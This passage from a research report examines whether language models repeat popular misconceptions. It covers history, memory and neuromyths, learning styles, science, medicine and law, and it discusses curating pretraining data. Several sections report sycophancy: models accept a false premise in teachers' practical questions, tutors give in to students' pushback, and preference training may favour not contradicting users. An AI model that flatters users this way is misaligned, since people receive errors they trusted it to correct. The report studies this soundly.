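A Russian speaker may reasonably expect an answer about the invention of radio to mention Popov, and it can do so without endorsing the claim that he invented it. The Soviet Union campaigned to establish him as the inventor, so Russian text about him may partly reflect state promotion.

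If the amount of text in each language explains the pattern, claimants with more text about them in a language should be named more often when the question is in that language. Guey and colleagues tested this using the length of each person's Wikipedia article in the language of the question. After they accounted for article length, the odds of naming a claimant in the associated language fell only slightly, from 1.59 to 1.50 times the odds in other languages. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because the length of a Wikipedia article is a poor measure of how much has been written about, for example, Popov in Russian. They also had no data on the languages in the models' training corpora.

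Other studies found smaller effects from changing the prompt's language. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate the historical development of five countries in English and in each country's own language. Ratings typically differed by 0.3 to 0.5 points between languages, much less than they differed between models. The models often reasoned in English whatever the language of the prompt, which may explain the similar ratings. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), switching from English to French, Russian or Chinese rarely changed which country a model sided with.

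The language of a question may therefore affect a model's overall judgement less than it affects which people and details the model mentions. The Romanian results don't fit this pattern well, but forcing a model to answer yes or no can turn a small shift in judgement into a complete reversal. A direct test would be to count the pages that credit Popov and those that credit Guglielmo Marconi in the Russian and English parts of an open corpus, then use both languages to question a model trained on that corpus.

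### Ignorance or popular error?

A model can also get history wrong because it has learned too little about a subject. Hauser and colleagues tested this in August 2024 using Seshat, a database of about 600 past societies that researchers compiled from academic sources. They asked models whether something, such as writing, was present or absent in a society at a given time, and whether the evidence was direct or only allowed an inference, which made four possible answers.

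GPT-4 Turbo did best of the seven models, with a balanced accuracy of 46%, where guessing would score 25%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers across the four categories, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 95.8% on a multiple-choice test of high school world history. When the questions that depended on inference were removed, it still scored only 60% on a test where guessing would give 50%.

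Most of these errors can't be popular myths, because few people have any beliefs about institutions in early Oceania. GPT-4 Turbo scored lowest on Oceania (38%), followed by Sub-Saharan Africa (42.6%). This would make sense if models are less accurate about places with less written about them, but GPT-4 Turbo scored only 44.4% on Europe, below its 49.2% on Latin America.

The amount of available text explains the results by period even less well. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% on 8000–6000 BCE and 38.7% on 1500–2000 CE, although far more text exists about recent centuries. Early societies may be easier because a model can infer from general knowledge that a Neolithic village had no coins or law courts. Hauser and colleagues suggest that recent history is harder for models because it is more complex.

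These models are now old, and the Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists results for only seven models. Other tests suggest that the gap between school-level and specialist knowledge has persisted. Hutchinson's *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compared five history tests and found that scores were much lower on global subjects than on Western ones, and on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which tests models on Polish school-leaving exams, cites earlier work that found models did worse on history from outside the English-speaking world, including French history.

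*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) compared models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students on questions about China's imperial examinations. The best models were competitive on historical reasoning, but on precise facts they were far behind historians who could consult reference works.

Gaps in training data may also explain some of the results from HistoricalMisinfo. Answers departed from the factual account for 38.4% of prompts about Guinea, compared with 11.4% for Germany. Ortu and colleagues suggest that training data includes fewer good English-language sources on some countries, whereas the crimes of Nazi Germany are exceptionally well documented. Wrong answers about Guinea should repeat the government's particular claims if the models learned its version of events, but should more often be vague or invented if the training data simply contained little about the country.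 Historians of Guinea could check the existing answers for this difference without running the models again.

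## Which scientific and psychological myths persist in web text?

In psychology, researchers have put the same statements to specialists and to the public, so the gap in belief is easier to measure than in history. In *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, Simons and Chabris (2011) polled 1,838 Americans by automated telephone call on six statements about memory, weighting the results to match the US population. They also gave the statements to people at a psychology conference, and treated the 16 professors who had studied memory for more than ten years as experts.

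| Statement | Public who agreed | Experts who agreed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with amnesia typically can't recall their own name or identity | 83% | 0% | 83 |
| Memory works like a video camera | 63% | 0% | 63 |
| People generally notice something unexpected, even when attending to something else | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| Hypnosis helps witnesses recall crimes accurately | 55% | 0% | 55 |
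| A memory doesn't change once it has formed | 48% | 0% | 48 |
| One confident eyewitness should be enough to convict | 37% | 0% | 37 |

Some of these gaps were smaller among people with more education, but none disappeared. Among people who gave an opinion, 78% of those who hadn't been to college accepted the video camera comparison, compared with 47% of those who had been to graduate school. Simons and Chabris chose statements they expected the public to get wrong, so the results don't measure what people know about psychology in general. They also worded every statement so that agreeing was wrong, which may have widened the gaps a little, because some people tend to agree with any statement in a poll.

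The newest matching surveys of the public and scientists on climate, evolution, vaccines and genetically modified (GM) food appear to date from 2014. Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (2015) compares the views of 2,002 American adults with those of 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The vaccine figures come from The Transmitter's *Lingering gaps permeate public perception of science*, a news report on the same surveys.

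| Statement | Public who agreed | Scientists who agreed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food is safe to eat | 37% | 88% | 51 |
| Food grown with pesticides is safe to eat | 28% | 68% | 40 |
| Human activity is the main cause of climate change | 50% | 87% | 37 |
| Humans have evolved over time | 65% | 98% | 33 |
| The law should require childhood vaccines | 68% | 86% | 18 |

AAAS members work in every branch of science, so most aren't specialists in any one of these subjects. The 87% for climate probably understates agreement among climate scientists. The vaccine statement is about policy, so someone can reject it while accepting that vaccines are safe. More recent surveys often cover only the public. In February 2026, for example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 69% of 1,650 American adults had at least moderate trust in vaccine scientists.

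Survey wording can also change the measured gap between public and expert opinion. In the 2014 survey, 57% of the public considered GM food unsafe. Two years later, 57% rated it at least as safe as other food, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey* (2016). Opinion may have shifted, but the later survey also compared GM food with other food, which is an easier standard to meet than being safe outright.

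Many people were also wrong about what scientists think. In 2014, 52% said scientists were divided over whether the universe began in a single violent event. Similarly, a web page may describe evolution accurately but call it controversial among biologists. Counting the pages that accept or reject evolution would not detect this error.

### A wide gap in belief, a narrow one in text

A belief can be common among people but rare in text. Most people who think memory works like a video camera have probably never written this down, while psychologists have written a good deal about why it doesn't.

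In Live Science's *From GMOs to Climate, Public Disagrees with Scientists*, the AAAS's chief executive, Alan Leshner, suggests that many people don't know what "genetically modified" means, while the dispute over evolution involves core religious beliefs. If Leshner is right, these two gaps between public and scientific opinion should look quite different in web text, because people who are unsure about GM food have little reason to publish anything, while religious organisations have a strong reason to write about evolution.

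The best available counts for climate come from Ceron and colleagues, whose political stance labels include one for environmental protection, covering climate action, green energy and limits on emissions. Among the documents that took a side, 80% supported such policies in Dolma (1,513 for, 376 against), 79% in RefinedWeb and 77% in The Pile. In the post-training data they examined, at least 95% did.

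These counts measure support for policies, not acceptance of the science. Someone can accept that humans are warming the planet and still oppose a subsidy for wind farms. But if four-fifths of the documents that take a side support action on the environment, it would be surprising if half the documents in these corpora denied human-caused warming. On this subject, web text may be closer to scientists' views than the American public was in 2014.

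The flat Earth theory shows the opposite pattern, since few people believe it but its supporters write a lot. Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2021), in *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job*, ran six searches on five search engines from three locations in March and May 2021. Two people read all 375 distinct pages among the first results and labelled their stance. For "flat earth", between 25% and 50% of the results on Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo promoted the theory. The share was higher on the Russian engine Yandex and close to zero on Google.

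A search for "flat earth" returns pages about the theory. Counting supporters and opponents in those results leaves out pages about time zones, satellites or long-haul flights, which take a round Earth for granted without mentioning the alternative. Models also train on these pages, which must vastly outnumber those that argue about the Earth's shape.

The results for "9/11" show how much this can distort a support ratio. No engine returned a page that debunked the conspiracy theories, and the accurate pages described the attacks without discussing the theories. The support ratio would therefore be 100% on any engine that returned even one page promoting a theory, even if most of its results were accurate.

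Tests also suggest that models do not necessarily adopt a belief because it is widespread. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether each of 50 statements from a book on popular psychology was true. The statements include the claims that memory works like a camera and that people use only 10% of their brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The human results used for comparison were 51% and 63%.

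All 50 statements were supposed to be false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would have scored perfectly. Some statements, such as the one that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm, also need more qualification than a plain "false".

The models had evidently learned both sides of many of these disputes. Koopman and Zuccon had each model write a passage defending a myth and then answer with that passage in the prompt. Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51%, GPT-4o 41% and Llama 4 4%. When the passage instead explained why the statement was a myth, GPT-4o accepted 8% and the others none.

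In another test, the researchers gave each model the best-matching passage from a general collection of web text. Acceptance of the myths generally fell, with Llama 4's dropping from 8% to zero, but Gemini's rose from 8% to 10%. The general decline suggests that many of the retrieved passages contradicted the myths, although the researchers didn't count them.

### Myths that teachers learn in training

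Misconceptions about the brain and learning, often called neuromyths, are a harder case because people with professional authority repeat them. The best known is that each pupil has a visual, auditory or kinesthetic (movement-based) learning style and learns more when lessons match it. Experiments have not found that matching lessons to learning styles improves learning.

*Belief in neuromyths among primary school teachers* (Adiguzel, Potvin and colleagues, September 2025) surveyed 1,257 teachers in 11 countries about 21 neuromyths. Thirteen were prevalent in every country. More than 90% of the teachers accepted learning styles, and a similar share accepted multiple intelligences, the idea that teaching should suit each child's dominant kind of intelligence.

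The teachers said they had acquired these beliefs mainly from training programmes, professional seminars, experience and intuition, and only to a small extent from the media and popular culture. They may misremember where they first encountered an idea, but their answers suggest that teacher-training materials are an obvious place to look for these myths in text.

Many neuromyths grew out of real research. Sparks (2025), in *The Top 5 Myths Elementary Teachers Believe About the Science of Learning*, traces the belief in "left-brained" and "right-brained" pupils to studies of epilepsy patients whose surgeons had separated the two halves of the brain. The belief that classical music makes infants cleverer came from an experiment in which college students did better on a spatial task after listening to Mozart. That experiment involved no children and measured no lasting effect. A page repeating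 either myth can look well sourced because it can cite a real study.

Experience can also reinforce a myth. A teacher who used only worksheets may add videos and practical activities to suit different learning styles, and the class may then do better. Kristin Simmers, a learning researcher whom Sparks interviewed, points out that the variety alone could explain the improvement, even if matching activities to pupils' styles had no effect.

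Teachers who agree with a myth don't always teach by it. BOLD's *Why is the learning styles myth so popular?* describes a study in which more than 80% of 60 teachers agreed that lessons could be tailored to learning styles. When they had to choose, only 46% picked a lesson that taught each pupil in one preferred style over a lesson that used all three styles for everyone.

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) cites an estimate that schools and universities spend millions each year on learning-style materials. Publishers therefore have a reason to produce text that assumes the theory is true, even if nobody sets out to argue for it.

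### When a teacher's question assumes the myth

A teacher planning a lesson is unlikely to ask a chatbot whether learning styles exist. *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) compares direct questions about myths with requests a teacher might make, using the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V3) and Gemini (Gemini 2.0).

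The researchers first asked the models to judge 20 neuromyths and 16 true statements about the brain as correct or incorrect, with "do not know" as a third option. They then worked with teachers to turn each myth into a practical question that assumed the myth was true. The learning-styles question, for example, was a request for teaching ideas "for my visual learners". Two raters each asked every model each version seven times, always in a new chat, and recorded whether the answer gave any hint that the assumption was wrong.

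The table gives the share of answers that accepted a false statement or failed to challenge it.

| How the myth appeared | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Practical question | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| Practical question, with a request for scientific evidence | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| Practical question, with an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions | 24% | 21% | 14% |

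The models correctly judged about 80% of all the direct statements, true and false, but only about 74% of the myths. Teachers in earlier surveys typically got 40% to 60% of such myths wrong. The models' errors were concentrated on certain statements. For example, all three consistently accepted the claim that exercises in coordinating movement and perception can improve literacy. Because the error rate is based on only 20 myths, each myth that a model always accepts adds five percentage points.

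The models lost their advantage on the practical questions, but no teachers answered these, so there is no human score for comparison. Leaving an assumption unchallenged also isn't always harmful. A model that suggests diagrams for "visual learners" may be giving advice that would help the whole class. Richter and colleagues recorded whether each answer challenged the myth but didn't rate the quality of its suggestions.

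In *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?* (Moeller and Spitzer, 2025), asking for scientific evidence helped much less than asking for corrections. The most successful prompt made both requests, so its gain over the evidence prompt came from the instruction to correct assumptions. A model can cite sound research on teaching with pictures without examining the idea that only some pupils need them.

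That instruction may also make models reject sound assumptions, which the experiment couldn't detect. Every practical question contained a false assumption, including those based on true statements, which the researchers had reversed. A model that objected to everything would therefore have scored perfectly. BOLD reports a similar effect in trainee teachers: those reminded to think critically believed fewer neuromyths but also became more sceptical of facts. A fair test of the instruction would include questions with sound assumptions and count how often the model wrongly "corrects" them.

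Richter and colleagues attribute the poor results on practical questions to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user's views. Training text could also explain them. Lesson plans that mention visual learners rarely discuss whether the category makes sense, so a model that has learned to write lesson plans might not discuss it either. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a base model the opening of such a lesson plan. If it continued without questioning the category, pretraining would be at least partly responsible, because a base model hasn't had the post-training that could make it agreeable.

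The models in the experiment are now old. *Check My Work?* (2025) tested sycophancy in a simulated educational setting and found that more capable models tended to show weaker effects.

### Mistakes in physics and biology

Students bring many mistaken ideas to science lessons without having read them anywhere. A child who pushes a toy car sees it stop when the pushing stops, and may conclude that anything moving needs a force to keep it going. Students also often explain evolution by purpose, as if giraffes grew long necks because they needed them.

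No published study appears to have counted how often web text supports such misconceptions. They may rarely be stated explicitly, because a student who holds one is more likely to use it in a homework question than to write an article defending it. Websites about physics and biology also mostly teach the standard account.

Newer models can still abandon that account under pressure. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors. They used 360 misconceptions from six subjects, including physics, chemistry and biology. In each conversation, a simulated student stated a misconception and then pressed the tutor to agree in one of three ways:

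- The student defended the mistake with advanced terms that didn't belong in the lesson, such as language from relativity in an introductory mechanics class.
- The student claimed that notes or a teacher supported it.
- The student asked the tutor not to say that the answer was wrong.

The 3,240 conversations included three levels of student confidence for each kind of pressure. GPT-5.2 gave in more often to claims of authority and appeals to feelings than to misplaced jargon, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave in to the jargon.

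These failures are weak evidence of how common the misconceptions are in training data. A language model wrote the misconceptions for the test, and the researchers scored the tutor's answer after the student had pushed back. A tutor could therefore explain a law of motion correctly, give in to the student, and fail despite having learned the right answer.

### What a filter for professional sources would keep

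The table uses invented figures to show how the support ratio for three false claims might change if a developer kept only pages by professionals in the relevant field. Each claim has 100 pages that either support or reject it, 40 of them by professionals.

| Claim | Professional pages in support | Other pages in support | Ratio before filtering | Ratio after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat | 0 of 40 | 45 of 60 | 45% | 0% |
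| Heavier objects fall faster in a vacuum | 2 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 20% | 5% |
| Pupils learn more when lessons match their learning style | 30 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 60% | 75% |

The filter works best on flat-Earth claims because campaigners publish mainly in their own outlets. Urman and colleagues found that most pages promoting conspiracy theories were on dedicated sites or social media, while much of the debunking was on scientific sites. Exceptions included a peer-reviewed article that used arguments from the movement claiming a cover-up of the September 11 attacks.

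Campaigns can also spread into sources that a filter would keep. *Augmented CARDS* (2024), a study of climate misinformation on Twitter, notes that news outlets and politicians take up claims that become prominent on social media. A filter that favours established news sites would let the resulting articles through. The study builds on CARDS, a classifier that recognises contrarian climate claims by their content and sorts them into types, such as attacks on the reliability of climate scientists. Researchers could run such a classifier on a pretraining corpus to measure the claims directly instead of relying on attitudes to environmental policy.

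Professional sources are usually reliable on mistakes that come from intuition, such as the one about falling objects, because correcting such mistakes is part of teaching the subject. But the filter would also discard forum threads in which a student makes the mistake and someone explains why it is wrong. Those threads could help a model answer similar students.

The filter makes the corpus worse on learning styles, because the profession teaches the error. Choosing authors who know more about the brain might not help either. *Prevalence of educational myths among Ecuadorian teachers* (2025) found that teachers who knew more about the brain believed more neuromyths, though they believed fewer myths about teaching methods. Richter and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found the same result for neuromyths among working teachers, and others that found the opposite among trainees.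 Teachers who read widely about the brain may pick up myths along with facts.

Not all professional sources repeat the myths. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Teachers' understanding of neuromyths* warns against them and points out that teacher training includes very little about how people learn. A list of trusted education sites could therefore include some that repeat a myth and others that rebut it. Reviews of experiments on learning would be a better guide to accuracy than a site's standing among teachers.

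Researchers would have to define the claim carefully to find out whether real professional pages resemble the invented ones. Many pupils do prefer pictures or speech, so a page is correct to report this, but wrong to claim that they learn more when lessons match the preference. A worksheet headed "for visual learners" may rely on that claim without stating it, so a stance classifier could miss it, as with the name "Gaussian elimination".

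## Which domains leave models most likely to repeat popular error?

No published test appears to use the same models, the same method of choosing false claims and the same scoring rule across medicine, law, history and science. A fair ranking of the domains would need all three.

TruthfulQA (2021), with 38 categories, came closest to answering this question. Lin and colleagues found that their best model was less truthful than the human baseline in almost every category, including the five largest. The results can't support a finer ranking. The largest category, general misconceptions, has 100 questions, but the others average 19, and a score from 19 questions has a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points. Some questions also went out of date, and Lin and colleagues removed them. *DISCO* (2025), a study of ways to steer models' answers, used a revised version with 791 questions.

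Small categories are still a problem in newer tests. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) covers nine kinds of false claim, from alternative medicine to urban legends, with only 42 to 72 questions on each across three languages.

### Three sets of claims, one method

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on health, science and general knowledge with the same procedure. The researchers took about 13,000 claims from three existing collections and worded each as five different queries, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. GPT-OSS 20B, one of the models tested, also judged whether each answer agreed with the claim. The table shows how often answers rejected false claims, averaged over the five wordings.

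| Model | Health | General knowledge | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 73% | 68% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 76% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 75% | 42% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71% | 67% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 61% | 59% | 33% |

Science looks by far the hardest domain, but specialists wrote its claims about research findings that most people have no opinion on, so the false ones weren't popular errors. The same models accepted 85% to 93% of the true science claims, so they may tend to agree with technical statements. The general-knowledge claims came from a game that rewarded players for writing statements that would fool others. Whether health or general knowledge is harder also depends on the model.

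Law's position varies even more between tests. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) attached real and invented citations to claims in law, medicine, science and general knowledge. Across seven models, the citations raised error rates least for legal claims. But *PARROT* (2025), which pressed models to accept false answers, lists international law among the fields where models accepted them more than 85% of the time. Other legal subjects fell into a middle group with medicine. Neither result is much evidence of how models handle popular misconceptions about law, since Khurana and colleagues took their false legal claims from the wrong options in multiple-choice questions about court rulings.

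The newest models are about equally accurate across domains on ordinary questions. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), four models, including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 4.8, correctly answered 90.4% of medical questions, 89.8% of science questions and 88.5% of legal questions, and these differences are within the margin of error. When shown a disagreement labelled as coming from an expert, the models reversed 5.4% of their medical answers and 9.4% of their legal ones. Another group of five models, tested on a larger set of questions, had reversed more answers in medicine (22.7%) than in law (18.7%).

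### Why scores from different tests don't combine

TruthfulQA shows how much a model's score falls when questions are chosen because the model gets them wrong. On the 380 questions that nobody had tried on GPT-3 beforehand, GPT-3's average truth score was 0.284, almost the same as the 0.287 of GPT-J, a model from another family. On the full set, GPT-3 scored 0.209 and GPT-J 0.261. These scores imply that GPT-3 scored about 0.14 and GPT-J about 0.24 on the other 437 questions, which Lin and colleagues had kept because GPT-3 didn't consistently answer them correctly.

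The choice of test questions can make a model look worse in one domain than in another. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in both medicine and law. If the test's creators discard 60 of the medical questions it got right, its medical score falls to 10 out of 40, or 25%, while its legal score stays at 70%. The BMJ Open audit used prompts that pushed chatbots towards bad health advice, so comparing its results with those of a law exam can't show whether models make more errors in medicine or law.

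Scoring rules differ too. TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as truthful, but Sathyanathan and colleagues count an answer that neither accepts nor rejects a false claim as a failure. A cautious model would do well on one test and badly on the other.

Models can make fewer errors than people on one subject and more on a closely related one. Koopman and Zuccon found that models accepted fewer psychological myths than people did. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), GPT-4, Claude and Gemini made more errors than people on 28 statements about autism (44.8%, compared with 36.2% for 178 participants in Spain). Autism belongs to both medicine and psychology, so a ranking of domains would depend partly on which one included these statements.

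### What should make an error more likely to be repeated?

Seven features of a subject could help predict how often models repeat its popular errors: the support ratio, whether the error takes one shared form, how much text explicitly corrects it, how much expert writing is openly available, how fast the truth changes, how much it varies by place, and who profits from the error. Explicit correction may help more than accurate text that never mentions the error. For example, a worker who asks about being fired unfairly needs to know that the employer doesn't need a good reason, and accurate text about pensions won't include that.

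The evidence for these features is uneven. Experiments with invented mathematics support the view that a shared form matters. The support ratio correlated only weakly with models' answers across Jia and colleagues' twelve medical claims. The models in *When Machines Get It Wrong* did better on widely debunked autism myths, which fits the idea that correction helps.

In the table, "measured" means researchers have counted the feature directly, at least for some claims or one country. "Indirect" means the evidence comes from surveys, search results, social media or individual examples.

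| Feature | Medicine | Law | History | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support ratio | Measured: 4% to 66% for twelve claims | Unknown | Indirect: social media posts about the Holocaust | Indirect: text about environmental policy |
| One shared form | Indirect: many myths have a fixed wording | Indirect: one belief about fairness, many wordings | Indirect: fixed for named myths, not for omissions | Indirect: teachers in 11 countries accept the same myths |
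| Explicit correction | Measured: opposing documents for twelve claims | Unknown | Unknown | Indirect: search results on conspiracy theories |
| Open expert text | Indirect: 30% to 50% of studies are free to read | Indirect: statutes and rulings are often public | Unknown | Indirect: same estimate as for medicine |
| Speed of change | Measured: verdicts changed on a third of the questions Cochrane reviewed more than once | Measured: half of Thai rulings cite provisions since amended or repealed | Unknown | Unknown |
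| Variation by place | Unknown | Indirect: examples from US states and England | Indirect: popular accounts vary more than the facts | Indirect: the facts rarely vary |
| Who profits | Measured: commercial sites supply many of the supporting pages | Unknown | Indirect: governments and political movements | Indirect: campaigners and sellers of teaching materials |

Only five of the 28 cells are measured, and four of those are for medicine. Medicine therefore has the best-documented errors, but models may be wrong more often in other domains.

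### An ordering within each domain

A domain's average depends heavily on which claims are included. The twelve medical claims have an average support ratio of 31.5% in Dolma. Without the three highest, the average would be 22%, and without the three lowest it would be 39%. Choosing different claims could therefore move medicine up or down a ranking of domains.

Comparisons within a domain are safer, especially when document counts and tests of models agree. The order below is still tentative.

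| Domain | Errors models are probably more likely to repeat | Errors models are probably less likely to repeat | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weight-loss advice, supplements and remedies such as magnets | Microchips in vaccines | Document counts, reviews of websites, tests of models |
| Law | Beliefs that seem fair but are true only in some places, such as needing a good reason to fire someone | Beliefs that are wrong throughout a country, such as undercover police having to identify themselves | Surveys of the public and reasoning from the features |
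| History | Softened official accounts of poorly documented events | Outright denial of well-documented crimes | Tests of models |
| Science | Teaching myths that professionals repeat, such as learning styles | Claims that scientists often rebut, such as a flat Earth | Surveys, search results, some tests of models |

The medical ranking has the best support. The legal ranking is closer to a prediction, because nobody seems to have tested models on these beliefs.

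Ortu and colleagues found that models consistently gave few non-factual answers when asked to check a historical fact. Iran had the highest rate of non-factual answers, 52.7%, but it came from a single event. Among countries with at least 50 events, Guinea had the highest rate at 38.4%, followed by China (17.8%), Japan (15.6%), and Russia and the Soviet Union (12.2%).

Across domains, models may be most likely to repeat an error when experts have largely ignored it, as with many claims about supplements, or when professionals repeat it themselves, as with learning styles. Models may repeat notorious falsehoods less often because so many people have written rebuttals.

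### What post-training changes

Post-training can change a model's answers without changing the pretraining corpus. It can teach a model to use facts it has already learned, or simply to be more cautious, and a truthfulness score may not show which happened.

When Lin and colleagues told GPT-3 in an early experiment to answer carefully and avoid common myths, the share of its answers that were true rose from 20% to 58%. But the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%, so most of the gain came from answers that gave little information. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human preferences, did better than the original on TruthfulQA. WebGPT, which could search the web, also did better than GPT-3 but still scored far below the human.

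Developers can also concentrate post-training on subjects where a wrong answer could do serious harm, so an assistant's weakest subjects may differ from its base model's.

Many recent models have also learned to write out their reasoning before they answer. In tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues, this raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. The researchers also read 240 cases in which reasoning models had supported a false claim, and found that the reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them.

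*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), from the company Giskard, reports that reasoning models were better at rejecting openly stated false claims, but no better at handling leading questions. It also found almost no link between a model's resistance to misinformation and its rating on LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Giskard suggests that users may prefer models that don't contradict them. If so, training a model on users' preferences could make it less likely to correct them.

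More scepticism isn't always better. When Khurana and colleagues presented claims without citations, Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors on 32% of the true claims and 17% of the false ones. A test containing only myths would not detect the higher error rate on true claims.

### What search supplies

A chatbot with web access can correct an error that remained after its training, or pick up a new one. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, August 2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They chose 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

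The chatbots debunked the narratives in about three-quarters of their 180 answers. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. All six chatbots met this standard when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't warn until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

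The narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, probably too late to be in much of the models' training data, so the result mostly reflects how well the chatbots found and judged current sources. It can't show how they would handle an old Soviet account of Kyshtym from memory.

Search helped some products more than others. Google's AI summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared. Ordinary search results left false stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful answers did. Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context, and that people rarely ask such questions.

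Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. His research also suggests that adding fact-checking articles to the training data can greatly improve models' answers. Explicit corrections may therefore help first through search and later through training.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, saw the first of these effects. From February 2026 it asked several models neutral questions about false claims just before publishing its corrections, then asked again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, many of them about fake or mislabelled images and videos, though this count doesn't show how often the models failed. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of an aeroplane window gave the right answer after the correction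 appeared, but two Gemini models kept describing an AI-generated image of the Earth as real. Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the products most people use.

### Are direct questions largely solved?

Current models can probably handle most well-known myths when someone asks about them directly. The best models in Koopman and Zuccon's test accepted only 8% of psychological myths. In NewsGuard's April 2026 test, Mistral's chatbot Le Chat gave false information in one of ten answers to neutral questions about state propaganda, and in six of ten when the question assumed the story was true.

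Sathyanathan and colleagues found a similar but usually smaller decline. The table shows the share of false claims each model rejected at each strength of wording.

| Wording | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 84% | 79% | 79% |
| User tentatively believes the claim | 79% | 71% | 69% |
| User treats the claim as established | 76% | 67% | 63% |
| User requests a supporting article | 70% | 61% | 50% |
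| User demands a supporting article | 59% | 63% | 30% |

The last two rows partly measure how readily models follow instructions, as the requests for revisionist history did. The third row better shows what happens when a user is simply mistaken. In that row, the share of false claims the models rejected was 8 to 16 percentage points lower than after a neutral question.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of this gap. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, tested 15 models on the same false claims, phrased in several ways. All of them did worse when a question implied the claim than when it asked whether the claim was true. For example, a question could imply that 5G towers are dangerous by asking how far away to live to avoid radiation. Knowing more about a false claim didn't reliably make a model better at correcting it. Le Jeune and colleagues found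 that a user's confident tone alone reduced debunking by up to 15% and had a significant effect on 10 of 17 models.

These tests may overstate how often models repeat popular errors in everyday use. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) points out that most real questions rest on true assumptions, and warns that models that check assumptions unreliably can give worse answers to ordinary questions. Guo and colleagues estimated that only about one in 500 conversations in a large public collection related to misinformation. If a model mishandled 40% of those, it would fail in about one conversation in 1,250.

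But that estimate covers harmful claims already in circulation and probably misses many everyday mistakes, such as a tenant's misunderstanding of a lease or a teacher's plan for "visual learners". People who hold such beliefs seldom ask whether they are true, so good results on direct questions are least informative about legal and teaching myths.

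## How could corpus measurement guide data curation?

Data curation means choosing, removing, weighting, labelling or adding text before a model is trained. Curators mostly judge whole pages or websites, using tools that rarely analyze the claims on a page. A map of individual claims, with a support ratio and a document count for each, would let them correct an error without discarding the text around it.

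### What current filters select for

Blocklists, which are lists of web addresses to exclude, remove very little. In the *Olmo 3* pipeline, address filters removed about 1% of the raw pages, while document-length rules removed 40%. FineWeb's blocklist targets adult content, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a corpus built from FineWeb.

Deduplication can favour old pages when it is done separately for each crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes an attempt to remove copies across all crawls at once. In one older crawl, the 10% of the text that was kept was worse than the 90% that was removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. FineWeb's developers therefore removed copies only within each of its 96 crawls. A page that stays online for years can appear in the corpus dozens of times, so an old hospital leaflet may appear more often than a recent correction.

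The same developers built FineWeb-Edu to select better text. They had the language model Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller classifier to imitate the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3. The filtering took 6,000 hours of computing on high-end chips and reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The rating instructions award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and a clear style, but don't mention accuracy, so a well-written lesson on the unsupported theory of visual and auditory learners could easily pass.

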